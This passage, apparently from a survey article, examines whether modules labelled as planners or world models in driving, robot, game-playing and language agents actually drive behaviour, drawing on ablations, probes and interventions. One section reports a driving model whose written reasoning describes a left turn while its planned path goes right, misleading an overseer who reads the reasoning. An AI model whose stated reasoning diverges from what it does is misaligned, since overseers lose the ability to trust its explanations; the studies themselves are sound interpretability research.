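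The loop computes a true Bellman update if the reward grid is right, the weights on the values equal the discount factor times the transition probabilities, and the same rule of movement holds in every cell. The third condition fails even in the corridor, because reaching the goal ends the run and the sliding weights, which are the same in every cell, can't be set to reflect this. On the third pass, the loop gives cell 3 a value of 1.81 instead of 1 because it counts a second reward for stepping off the goal and back on. The agent would still walk to the goal, but the update would be correct only if the run never ended.

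A trained network can depart further from the algorithm. The loss rewards only the right action, so the weights on values can be negative or add up to one or more, which discounted probabilities can't. The channels also don't have to match individual actions, since the last layer can combine them. Tamar and colleagues allowed for some of this by assuming only that the loop plans in some learned environment whose best plan is informative about the best plan in the real one. But if the weights are not discounted probabilities, the loop has no learned environment to plan in.

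In *Gated Path Planning Networks*, Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) pointed out that a value iteration network is a recurrent convolutional network with an unusual activation function, the maximum, and that it is unstable to train and sensitive to its random starting weights. Their version keeps the convolution but replaces the maximum with the gates of an LSTM, a standard recurrent network. A gate is a learned number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state to keep or how much new information to add. No part of this update is designed to hold a Q-value or pick the best action.

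The gated network learned faster, was less sensitive to its settings and generalised better, across several maze sizes and rules of movement. It also worked in a 3D environment that it saw only through first-person images. So finding paths didn't require the maximum over actions. Lee and colleagues changed the design instead of examining what the original had learned, so the result doesn't establish that trained value iteration networks compute something other than value iteration. It also doesn't show whether the gated network plans. A recurrent convolution can spread distances outward from a goal with gates as well as with a maximum, and an agent that compared those distances would be considering alternatives.

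### What MuZero's search contributes

There is little doubt that MuZero plans, because programmers wrote its search procedure. The branches of the search tree are alternative actions, the learned model predicts their consequences, and the search visits branches with higher predicted values more often. The predictions may be poor for actions the agent rarely takes, but MuZero is still planning when it uses them. It is uncertain how much of the agent's skill depends on searching at the moment of decision.

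The visit counts from the search determine the agent's action and serve as the policy module's training targets. Suppose the policy module gives "left" and "right" a probability of 50% each, and a search of 50 simulations tries right 40 times and left 10 times. The agent will probably step right, and training will move the policy module's probability for right from 50% towards 80%. The next search from a similar situation starts with this better guess. After enough repetitions, the policy module gives the search's answer on its own.

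Hamrick and colleagues separated these effects in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained versions of MuZero that used the full search only to make training targets, only to choose actions during training, or for both. They compared these with the complete system, which also searches at test time. The tests covered eight environments, including simulated robots, Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 9 × 9 Go.

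Planning helped most during learning, by supplying better targets for the policy module and leading the agent into more useful situations to learn from. Once an agent had trained with search in both roles, searching at test time usually added little. Shallow search trees did as well as deep ones except in the hardest reasoning tasks. Planning alone was not enough for agents to generalise well to new situations.

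In most of these environments, then, the search is useful mainly for training the policy module, a role the diagram doesn't show. A developer could switch the search off after training to save computation and lose little performance. The remaining agent would have no module that compares alternatives, and an overseer would have no search tree to inspect. But planning at decision time still matters in board games. Guei and colleagues found that longer searches improved play in Go and Gomoku.

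### Two modules at two speeds

The planner in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, is a learned network, so its name is less certain to fit. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two coupled modules, a high-level one for "slow, abstract planning" and a low-level one for "rapid, detailed computations". HRM receives a puzzle as a grid and returns a completed grid, rather than acting step by step as an agent would. With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training puzzles per task, it solved 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus, and 74.5% of a set of 30 × 30 mazes. It also scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, where each task is to find the rule that connects pairs of coloured grids.

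The two modules have identical architectures. They differ in how often they run, what they receive and where their output goes:

- The *low-level module* runs at every step. It updates its own state from that state, the high-level state and the puzzle.
- The *high-level module* runs once after every few low-level steps. It updates its own state from that state and the low-level state, and never receives the puzzle directly.
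- The *output layer* reads the answer from the high-level state alone.

In the main experiments, HRM calls its modules in the order low, low, high, low, low, high. These six calls make up a segment, and an outer loop runs up to 16 segments, passing both states from each one to the next. During training, the network gives an answer after every segment, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error in that answer. A small extra layer learns to predict whether the answer is already right, so that training can move on to another puzzle when it is. At test time, HRM runs all 16 segments, for a total of 96 calls.

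Wang and colleagues explain the hierarchy by analogy with the brain, where some regions work more slowly than others. In their account, the high-level module directs the overall strategy, and the low-level module does the search or refinement that each step requires. They support this with measurements showing that the high-level state settles steadily, while the low-level state settles within each cycle and jumps when the high-level state changes. The update schedule alone would produce some of this pattern, since the low-level module gets a new input only when the high-level module runs.

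Their most striking evidence is a difference in dimensionality. The participation ratio estimates how many directions a set of vectors varies in:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. If four directions have equal variance, the ratio is 4, and if all the variance lies along one direction, it is 1. Over 100 Sudokus, the trained high-level state had a ratio of 89.95 and the low-level state 30.22. In an untrained network with random weights, the figures were 40.75 and 42.09. The high-level ratio also rose as the number of puzzles grew from 10 to 100, while the low-level ratio stayed stable. Wang and colleagues compare this with the mouse cortex, where areas higher in the hierarchy have higher ratios.

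The comparison with random weights is good evidence that training made the two states different, but weak evidence of planning, because the ratio measures how much a state varies, not what the variation represents. The answer comes from the high-level state, so that state must differ whenever two puzzles have different solutions, whether or not it holds a strategy. Wang and colleagues call the evidence correlational and leave the causal role of the hierarchy for future work.

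Wang and colleagues also decoded HRM's provisional answers. In mazes, the network seemed to mark several routes at once and then drop the blocked ones. In Sudoku, it seemed to try digits and backtrack, like a depth-first search. This would satisfy the condition on alternatives, but for the network as a whole rather than for its planner module, and the evidence depends on how a person interprets a series of pictures. Wang and colleagues do not claim to know which algorithm HRM implements.

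### Versions without a high-level module

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM on the benchmark's hidden tasks and then changed parts of HRM's design. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that HRM scored 32% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which the foundation considers impressive, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, which it does not consider meaningful progress.

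The researchers then replaced both modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training system. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, even though its settings had not been tuned. With a single pass of the outer loop, the two performed equally well. HRM did better with more passes, but it also used more computation, which may explain part of its lead.

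The outer loop mattered far more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Much of this benefit came from training, as it did with MuZero's search. A network trained with up to 16 passes but run with only one at test time beat a network trained with one pass by more than 15 points.

At test time, HRM receives a single input grid and a task identifier, but not the example pairs that show the rule, so the rule must already be in the weights. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on examples from the 400 evaluation tasks, it still scored 31%, compared with the 41% originally reported. Working out the rule is the part of an ARC task that most resembles forming a strategy, and in HRM, gradient descent does this before the high-level module runs on the test grid.

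Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed HRM's high-level module and doubled the low-level module from four layers to eight. The new network performed as well as HRM or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Both this study and ARC Prize's support the finding that a separate high-level module is unnecessary, or nearly so.

Neither study shows what the high-level module does in a trained HRM. The researchers trained new networks without it, and other parts of those networks could learn to perform its function. Disabling the module after training would instead test whether that particular network relies on it. In HRM, the result would be easy to misread, because erasing the high-level state also erases the answer.

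The answer may also depend on the task. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compares HRM and two successors in six domains, using the same training and evaluation methods, and reports that explicit hierarchy has "domain-dependent benefits".

### A draft answer instead of a plan

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces HRM's two networks with one small one. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) argues that Wang and colleagues' high-level state is just the encoded current answer, and that the low-level state is a scratchpad for improving it. On her account, the two states do not form a hierarchy, and a solver needs to keep the question, its latest answer and a record of how it reached that answer.

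TRM uses the same weights for both jobs. The network updates the scratchpad six times from the puzzle, the answer and the scratchpad, and then updates the answer from the old answer and the scratchpad. The presence or absence of the puzzle in the input is enough to indicate which job to do. Jolicoeur-Martineau compared several versions on Sudoku-Extreme:

| Design | Networks | States | Accuracy |
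|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 2 | 2 | 55.0% |
| TRM with separate networks | 2 | 2 | 82.4% |
| TRM | 1 | 2 | 87.4% |
| TRM with a divided scratchpad | 1 | 7 | 77.6% |
| TRM with one state | 1 | 1 | 71.9% |

The gap between HRM and TRM overstates the benefit of using a single network, because TRM also trains through a full cycle of updates, while HRM uses a shortcut that corrects only the last call to each module. With a similar shortcut, TRM falls to 56.5%. A fairer test of merging the modules compares TRM with two networks, which scores 82.4%, to TRM with one, which scores 87.4% with half the parameters. This supports the finding that a separate planning network is unnecessary. But TRM drops to 71.9% when it keeps only one state, so keeping two was useful in this design.

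Her account of the high-level state belongs under the third finding, that the module performs a different computation. The evidence comes partly from a Sudoku example, in which the high-level state decodes to the solution and the low-level state does not, and partly from the design, since training makes the output layer read the answer from the high-level state after every segment. The example doesn't rule out that the high-level state also holds a strategy. Still, a draft answer is enough to explain everything Wang and colleagues measured in that state, including why it varies in more directions when there are more puzzles.

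### A slow state that limits memorising

Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that the one-state version is weaker because the network has to store its answer in the scratchpad and so runs short of room. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, offer another explanation, that the answer state helps by making it harder for the network to memorise its training puzzles. They argue that it does this because it changes slowly and is the only route to the output.

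To test the idea, they built a network with one state and one update. At each call, every channel in the state moves part of the way towards the network's new output:

s ← (1 − a)·s + a·(new output).

The rate a ranges from 1 in the fastest channel, which holds only the latest output, to 1/49 in the slowest, where an output from 30 calls ago still has about 54% of the weight of the latest one. The network reads all the channels when it updates the state, but the answer comes only from the slower half.

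This design's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme peaked at 92.1% and was 91.2% at the end of training. In the same experiments, TRM peaked at 88.3% and fell to 77.3%. When Glass and colleagues removed the slow averaging, the one-state network solved 99.3% of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of new ones. If the network had lacked capacity, it should have struggled with the training puzzles too, so this result favours their explanation over Jolicoeur-Martineau's. Letting the answer come from every channel lowered the final accuracy to 86.9%, and giving all channels the same rate lowered it to 81.9%.

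So the slow state helps the network generalise from few examples, which would explain how researchers could find that a "high-level planning" module helps on some tasks even if it never plans. However, Glass and colleagues tested successors of HRM, and the high-level module in HRM itself might do more. They also acknowledge that, although they removed TRM's second state and nested loops, their single state keeps a version of the old division, with fast channels for working and slow channels for the answer.

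### Sudden solutions and false ones

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, examined how HRM's state changes from one segment to the next. Averaged over many Sudokus, the error falls smoothly, as one would expect if each segment improved the answer a little. On individual puzzles, the error usually drops quickly to a plateau, stays there for many segments, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never reaches zero.

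The plateaus often occur near false fixed points, which are states that the network keeps returning to although they encode a wrong answer. HRM reached the solution in a step or two when it started close to the right fixed point, but when it started closer to a false one, it stayed there for many segments or for good. In the example that Ren and Liu mapped, the false fixed point was a shallow minimum in the number of conflicts (digits repeated in a row, column or box), so any small change to the answer would add conflicts before it removed them. They caution that this doesn't prove the network is minimising conflicts.

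HRM also sometimes failed on puzzles that a beginner could solve. Given a Sudoku with only one row or one cell missing, it sometimes found the solution and then changed it to a wrong answer, and sometimes never found it. It found and kept the correct answer only about 75% of the time. A solver that compared the nine possible digits for a single empty cell would find that eight break a rule, so HRM evidently did not reliably choose digits by their consequences on these puzzles. However, the training set contained only very hard puzzles, and adding partly solved ones removed the failure.

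Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses more than it reasons, and they improved its results by giving it more guesses. Solving copies of each puzzle with the digits relabelled raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Combining this with ten saved versions of the network and the easier training puzzles raised it to 96.9%, but required many more runs per puzzle.

"Guessing" is probably too strong for the evidence from single puzzles. A program that tries one branch at a time and backtracks would also show little progress until it found the right branch, and then finish quickly. The false fixed points are harder to reconcile with such a search, because it would leave a dead end once it found a conflict. They support the finding that HRM's computation differs from the depth-first search that Wang and colleagues thought they saw.

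This finding concerns HRM as a whole, because Ren and Liu treat each segment as a single function. Their study cannot show whether the high-level module directs the low-level one. To settle that, researchers would need to intervene on the two states in a trained network. For example, they could take the high-level state from one Sudoku and insert it while the network is partway through another. If the state is a draft answer, the first puzzle's digits should appear in the second. If it is a strategy, the digits should still fit the second puzzle, but the network should fill them in in a different order. Rodrigues and Kang have begun to study the separate roles of the two states in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), and they also check whether the features that probes pick out are the ones that affect the computation.

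## Plans and scene descriptions passed between components in driving, robot and language-agent systems

HRM's two modules exchange vectors, and finding out what those vectors hold takes probes and interventions. Many driving, robot and language agents instead pass along something that people can read, such as a list of nearby road users, a video of a predicted future or a plan in plain English. Anyone can check whether the list includes the pedestrian, but it is harder to check whether the next component acts on the list. People can easily forget to check this when the interface is readable, because a sensible action that follows a sensible plan appears to be caused by it.

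### Driving planners that barely respond to the road

An end-to-end driving system usually has three stages. Perception turns camera images into detected vehicles, pedestrians and lane boundaries, prediction forecasts where other road users will go, and planning returns the path the car should take over the next few seconds. Many systems also receive the *ego status*, which is the car's own speed, acceleration and heading.

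Researchers often score planners *open loop*, meaning the system plans from a recording and never drives the path it plans. The usual score is the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) examined this score on nuScenes, a standard collection of recorded drives. The paper compared two full systems, VAD and UniAD, with Ego-MLP, a small network that receives the car's own state of motion (its "ego status") and a command such as "turn left", but no images. It also counted how often planned paths ran into the edge of the road.

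| Planner | Average distance from the human's path | Paths that hit a curb |
|---|---|---|
| Carry straight on at the present speed | 0.83 m | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no images | 0.35 m | 2.93% |
| VAD, ego status in the planning stage | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| VAD, no ego status | 1.25 m | 3.82% |
| UniAD, ego status in the planning stage | 0.46 m | 1.59% |
| UniAD, no ego status | 1.03 m | 1.93% |

A network that received no information about the road planned about as well as systems with complete perception and prediction stages, as measured by the distance between planned and recorded trajectories. The full systems came close to it only when their planning stage also received the ego status, which describes the car's own motion, such as its speed.

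These comparisons show that a planner can score well without perception, but they don't show that any given planner ignores it. Li and colleagues tested that directly by changing the inputs to one trained version of VAD. When they replaced every camera image with a blank one, its object-detection score fell from 45.5 to zero, but the average distance rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the images and halved the stated speed, the distance rose to 3.19 metres. A stated speed of zero raised it to 6.16 metres, about twice as much, so the length of the planned path appears to be nearly proportional to the stated speed.

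A careful driver's plan also depends on speed, so that sensitivity is not itself a fault. It is more surprising that the planner performed almost as well without seeing the road. One reason is that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is driving straight ahead, where continuing is usually right whatever the perception stage outputs. The average can therefore hide situations in which the scene does matter. With blank images, the share of VAD's paths that hit a curb rose from 2.47% to 3.71%. When Li and colleagues trained their own simple planner to recognise the road map as well, its collisions with other road users on turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, although it did worse on straight roads and its average distance score worsened.

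### Removing road users one at a time

Blanking the cameras removes everything at once, whereas *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined road users individually in SparseDrive, another end-to-end system. SparseDrive represents each road user it detects as a separate vector. The researchers set one of these vectors to zero, reran only the planning stage and measured the relative change in the planned path, which they call that road user's influence. They did this for 4,016 detections in 81 frames from nuScenes.

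To decide which road users ought to matter, they gave each a plausibility score from its position, motion and type:

ρ = c · max(π, τ) · ω.

Here c is the detector's confidence, π measures overlap with the strip of road the car is about to use, τ is higher the sooner a collision could happen, and ω is a weight for the type of road user. A car directly ahead, with c = 0.9, π = 1 and ω = 1, scores 0.9. A stationary car well to the side has π = τ = 0 and scores zero. Guo and colleagues call road users with a score of at least 0.6 causal and those below 0.2 spurious.

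The average influence was 0.046 for causal road users and 0.005 for spurious ones, a ratio of about 9.5. So SparseDrive's planning stage does respond to the output of its perception stage, and mostly to the right road users. But the most influential spurious road user in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as the average causal one. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence of occasional severe errors. Their comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem because it compares a maximum with an average. By one count in the study, there were about 40 spurious road users per frame and fewer than one causal one. The largest of 40 small effects will usually be well above their mean.

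The researchers then masked the road users that had a large influence and a low plausibility score, an average of 1.63 per frame. The distance from the human's path rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, and the collision rate rose from zero to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues conclude that distance cannot be used to tell whether a planner relies on the wrong things. Some of the masked road users may also have been informative. For example, a row of stationary cars in the next lane may mean that the light is red, even though none of them is in the way. These cars would get a low plausibility score, and nuScenes has no labels that show whether they are informative.

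Guo and colleagues tested their method in simulated scenes on a planner they had built with known faults, such as braking for mailboxes beside the road. Of the objects the method flagged, 95% were ones the planner wrongly relied on, and it found 89% of all such cases. When objects were flagged only by how much they influenced the plan, the first figure fell to 34%, because this also flags objects that should change the plan, such as a car about to cut in.

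### Reasons written before a driving plan

Some newer driving agents use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. The model first writes out its reasoning about the scene, then gives the path as a list of positions. The reasoning is an interface between two parts of the same network's output, and developers hope it will improve the path and explain it.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a driving model's planned path depends on its written reasoning. They built a training set of about 50,000 driving situations, each with an explanation by GPT-4.1 of what the human driver did next, and trained several versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model with different inputs and outputs removed. One of the inputs, called the *priors*, is a text description of the car's present state, recent movements and route.

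| What the agent had | Open-loop score at 3 seconds | Closed-loop score at 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Images, priors and written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and priors | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Priors only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and written reasoning | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Neither the written reasoning nor the images affected the score. Removing the priors hurt performance a lot in open-loop tests, but much less in closed-loop tests, where a simulator moves the car according to its plans. An agent trained without the priors could therefore drive to some extent using the images and its written reasoning. Training with the priors did little to make the agent rely on either.

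Each row describes a separately trained agent, so Song and colleagues also checked whether the full agent relied on its own reasoning. They stopped it after the reasoning, replaced the stated driving decision with an incompatible one from a different situation, and let it continue. The open-loop score was 92.39, almost unchanged from 92.56. They left the scene description unaltered, but the decision is the part an overseer would most want the path to follow.

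In another test, Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded movements, so that a history of drifting left became one of drifting right. They used a version of the agent that had been trained further by reinforcement learning, with rewards for accurate plans. In every output they inspected, the written reasoning was still correct given the images, but the path followed the false history. For example, the reasoning described a left turn while the path went right. While producing the path, this version directed 19.4% of its final-layer attention to the written reasoning, 27.0% to the priors and 1.8% to the images. A component can therefore attend substantially to a text without following it, so measuring attention is a poor substitute for changing the text and checking whether the output changes.

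Someone who read only the reasoning would have approved a left turn, but the car would have turned right. The reasoning had the content it was claimed to have, but the system did not use it as claimed.

### Imagined futures in robot controllers

Robot systems often pass a predicted future instead of a written plan. In *MinD* (Chi, Ge and colleagues, 2025), a slow video generator predicts how the scene will develop, an adapter compresses the result, and a fast policy turns it into arm movements. The generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step. A watchable video takes many steps, which is too slow for control, so the policy receives the result of just one. The policy therefore never receives the video that people can inspect, which is a different output of the same generator.

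MinD succeeded in 63.0% of attempts across seven simulated tasks, such as closing a box or sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Chi and colleagues then interfered with the signal in several ways, which they describe only briefly:

| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 63.0% |
| Disturbed output from the video generator | 42.5% |
| Masked output from the adapter | 36.8% |
| Generator output taken from a failed attempt | 35.0% |
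| Random vectors in place of the adapter's output | 31.2% |
| A different text instruction | 30.6% |
| Frozen generator, with no imagined future | 28.5% |

The paper concludes that the imagined future causally influences the robot's actions. The drops in performance are large enough to rule out a policy that ignores the signal, as the corridor agent's last module did. But the drops would be much the same if the policy used the signal as something other than a forecast. The generator's output also carries information about the present scene and the instruction, so a policy that used it only to find the box would fail just as badly when random numbers replaced it.

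The interventions also give the policy inputs unlike any in its training, which can itself cause failures. Chi and colleagues trained a simpler version on actions alone, with no video, and it succeeded in 44.0% of attempts, more than any damaged version of the full system. The drops in success must therefore come partly from giving a bad signal to a policy trained to use a good one, and not only from losing the forecast.

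The training experiments give another reason for doubt. Removing the loss that rewards accurate video made the generated videos worse, but the policy's success rate was 64.0% without that loss and 63.4% with it. Also removing the loss that aligns the video signal with the policy's input lowered the success rate to 58.3%. The policy seems to depend more on this alignment than on accurate video prediction.

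Giving the policy the output from a failed attempt comes closest to a test of forecasting. If the policy treated that output as a prediction to carry out, the robot should repeat the same failure, perhaps by closing its gripper beside the same object. A success rate doesn't show whether the robot repeated that failure or failed in some other way. A more informative test would be to start from one scene, supply a signal for a different but possible future, in which the arm reaches for the left cup instead of the right one, and record which cup the robot picks up.

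People can still often tell from the generated video whether an attempt fails. In 100 attempts, human judges who saw the video correctly identified 37 of the 50 failures and 38 of the 50 successes. Chi and colleagues propose using the videos as a warning signal, which doesn't require the policy to act on them. A badly lit or unusual scene might spoil both the video and the movement, so a bad video could warn of a bad movement without causing it.

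Later studies of systems that produce robot movements from images and instructions separate some of these effects. In *ALAM* (2026), a model generates its actions together with a stream of vectors meant to represent how the scene changes from one frame to the next. The full system succeeded in 85.0% of attempts on 50 simulated tasks, compared with 47.9% for the same base model without the vectors. Blocking the connection from the vectors to the actions, without retraining, reduced success to 76.4%. About three quarters of the improvement remained, so most of it presumably came from training with the vectors, much as MuZero's search was most useful for producing training targets.

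Shuffling the vectors' order in time reduced success to 75.3%. The drop could mean that the order of predicted events matters, or that the system is unfamiliar with shuffled vectors. *ALAM* presents these interventions only as a check that the system uses the vectors at all. On the hardest group of tasks, every intervention raised the success rate, from 82% to 88% or 90%.

*See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) separates the effect of a forecast from that of the extra computation used to make it, in a navigation system that produces four "dreamed" vectors before choosing where to go. Without the vectors, the robot collided in 18.05% of runs. The rate was 15.90% when the vectors were included but not trained to predict anything, and 13.45% when they were trained to predict the system's own future representations. Nearly half of the improvement therefore required no forecast. Training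 the vectors to predict a different network's representations raised the rate to 22.00%, so forecasting in an unsuitable representation was worse than not forecasting.

A robot policy may also work without generating video. *Future Representation Distillation for Imagination-free World Action Models* (2026) reports that DreamFree, which uses predictive representations but no generated video, succeeded in 64% of real-world trials, compared with 56% for the video-generating DreamZero, and ran 17.8 times as fast. On the tasks where DreamZero always failed, its video was inaccurate in most attempts. Its actions might have followed the bad video, or the same situations might have caused errors in both the video and the actions.

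### Paired plans and the agent's default

Language agents, which use a language model to operate tools such as databases and booking systems, often work from a written plan. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) shows how deleting the plan and checking whether the agent acts differently can be a misleading test of whether the agent uses it. Other studies could copy the design of the paper's main experiment.

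They chose 160 tasks in which the agent could usefully look up either of two things, A or B, first, without changing any records. For example, a customer might have asked about two orders. For each task they prepared two plans that were identical except for the stated priority. In one pair, one plan began by saying that investigating the ratings of a list of Paris hotels "comes first", and the other said the same about their prices. The agent ran twice with the A-first plan, twice with the B-first plan and once with no plan, each time from the same starting point. With two wordings of each plan and two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, there were 3,200 runs in total. The researchers stopped each run as soon as the agent had looked up A or B, or had done something else that ended the test.

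The next table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent looked up A first. Retail and airline are simulated customer-service jobs, and AgentDojo covers office, travel and banking applications.

| Tasks and model | A-first plan | No plan | B-first plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Luna | 90.9% | 84.9% | 0.3% |
| Retail, mini | 81.3% | 75.5% | 4.4% |
| Airline, Luna | 99.1% | 89.3% | 0.0% |
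| Airline, mini | 95.5% | 71.4% | 2.7% |
| AgentDojo, Luna | 85.4% | 66.7% | 18.1% |
| AgentDojo, mini | 87.5% | 66.7% | 18.8% |

Someone who compared only the first two columns for Luna's retail tasks would find that the plan changed the choice by 6.0 percentage points, and might conclude that the agent hardly used it. Changing the priority from A to B moved the same choice by 90.6 points. Li, Ning and Kong relate the two numbers by an identity:

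(A-first − B-first) = (A-first − no plan) + (no plan − B-first),

which here gives 90.6 = 6.0 + 84.6. The agent looked up A in most cases anyway, so an A-first plan had little room to change anything. Across the six rows, the A-first plan raised the choice of A by 5.7 to 24.1 points above the default, while the B-first plan raised the choice of B by 48.6 to 100 points.

Two runs with the same plan gave different outcomes in 0% to 18.1% of cases, depending on the model, tasks and plan. For Luna in retail with the A-first plan, the figure was 4.7%, so comparing a single run with the plan to a single run without it could easily suggest a false effect or hide a real one.

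The same numbers show that agreement between plan and action is weak evidence that the agent follows its plan when it would probably have taken that action anyway. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Luna acts on the plan or that it ignores the plan and behaves as it would without one. Luna then looks up A after an A-first plan. The probability of that is 90.9% if Luna acts on the plan and 84.9% if it ignores it, a ratio of only 1.07, so the observer's confidence that the plan matters should rise from 50% to about 52%. If Luna instead looks up B after a B-first plan, the probabilities are 94.0% and 2.6%, and the observer's confidence should rise from 50% to about 97%.

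The default can also depend on the order of a list. In a second experiment, with 40 tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash as a third model, A was the first record in the customer's account and B the last. The researchers then reversed the list and changed nothing else. With no plan, the share of Luna's retail runs that looked up A fell from 96.7% to zero, so the apparent effect of the A-first plan over no plan rose from 3.3 to 100 points. Switching from the A-first to the B-first plan had an effect of 100 points with either order.

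The default can also override the plan. In the Paris hotels example, Luna requested prices in all five runs, including the two in which the plan put ratings first. If only the prices-first plan had been tested, Luna would have appeared to follow the plan every time.

Although the plans strongly controlled the first step, the agents may not have needed them. In a third experiment, a single sentence stating the priority changed how often the agents chose A in the retail and airline tasks by 86.7 to 100 points, about as much as the full plan did. When Li, Ning and Kong let 1,080 runs continue to the end, the plans had no clear effect on whether the agents completed those tasks. Luna's success rate in retail was 80.0% with no plan, 77.8% with the A-first plan and 75.6% with the B-first plan.

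The same problem affects the driving studies. If a driving agent's written reasoning usually recommends what the car's recent movements already suggest, deleting it changes little, whether or not the agent would follow a different recommendation. Song and colleagues' replacement test, which used a contradictory decision, is the counterpart of a B-first plan. The driving agent failed that test, while the language agents mostly passed theirs.

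One difference between the two may be the source of the text. The language agents received their plans from outside, in the channel that developers use for instructions, whereas the driving agent wrote its own reasoning. A plan that an agent writes for itself tends to describe what the agent was going to do anyway, because the same network produces the plan and the action. The two will then almost always agree, so an overseer learns little from their agreement about whether changing the plan would change the action.

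## Planning and world models found outside the modules named for them

An agent whose written plan has no effect on its actions may still plan in another module. If it does, the label "planner" fails on exclusivity, the claim that no other module does the same work. The clearest evidence comes from agents with no module named planner or dynamics model, because any planning researchers find in them must happen in a module with another name.

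### Routes in the memory of a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. It can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that plays the game well. Its diagram has an encoder, three recurrent layers and a final module that returns an action and a value. Each recurrent layer keeps a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers (one per channel) for every square. The three layers run three times before each action.

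The agent was trained model-free, which means it learned from rewards without an explicit dynamics model. Yet the trained network behaves as if it plans. It outperforms MuZero at Sokoban, and it solves more levels when given extra time to compute before its first move. But a large collection of learned heuristics might produce the same behaviour, so Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside the network (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

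Probes were trained to predict two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were the four directions and "never", and the right one depended on what the agent did in the rest of the level. Each probe was a linear classifier with only 160 weights that received the network's memory at a single square. These probes did far better than similar ones that received the board itself, so the network had already computed most of what was needed to predict its own future moves.

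The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately. The evidence that the network evaluates its routes comes from selected examples and is weaker than the evidence that it forms them.

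To test whether the routes control behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's memory at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

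| Route changed | Success with the probes' vectors, by layer | Success with random vectors, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6%, 90.1%, 98.8% | 33.7%, 29.8%, 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 56.2%, 72.7%, 80.6% | 31.5%, 30.9%, 4.1% |

The intervention specified only the start of the long route, so the network had to produce the rest. The result is therefore better evidence of planning than one from an intervention that specifies every move.

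### How the network extends and prunes a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found they could read the plan without a probe. They examined all 96 channels in the memory of a trained DRC and identified 59 as *path channels*, which hold parts of planned routes. For example, a "box right" channel is active at each square from which the agent will push a box to the right. Some channels hold roughly the next ten moves and others hold later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

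The researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, so the network had to recompute these channels from the current board. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The researchers also edited channels to change the agent's next action. Editing the box-movement channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for interventions based on a probe. For the agent-movement channels, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan, so interventions based on a probe can be a poor way to change the plan.

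Because individual channels hold the routes, the weights between channels show how the network builds them. It does so in five stages:

1. *Starting*: weights leading from the image activate path channels next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. *Extending*: a small grid of weights, called a plan extension kernel, spreads each path one square further. A box pushed right lands one square to the right, so activity in "box right" at one square increases activity at the next. Other kernels work backward from the targets, and weaker ones allow turns.
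3. *Stopping*: walls and targets add negative activity, which keeps a path from growing through them.
4. *Pruning*: the same kernels carry negative activity back along a path that has hit an obstacle. The path fades, and an alternative can grow in its place.
5. *Choosing*: channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so the most active direction wins.

The second stage contains part of a dynamics model, since the kernels encode where each push moves a box, but the diagram has no module for this. The computation happens in the recurrent layers, whose memory most diagrams would label a latent state. The encoder helps to start the plan.

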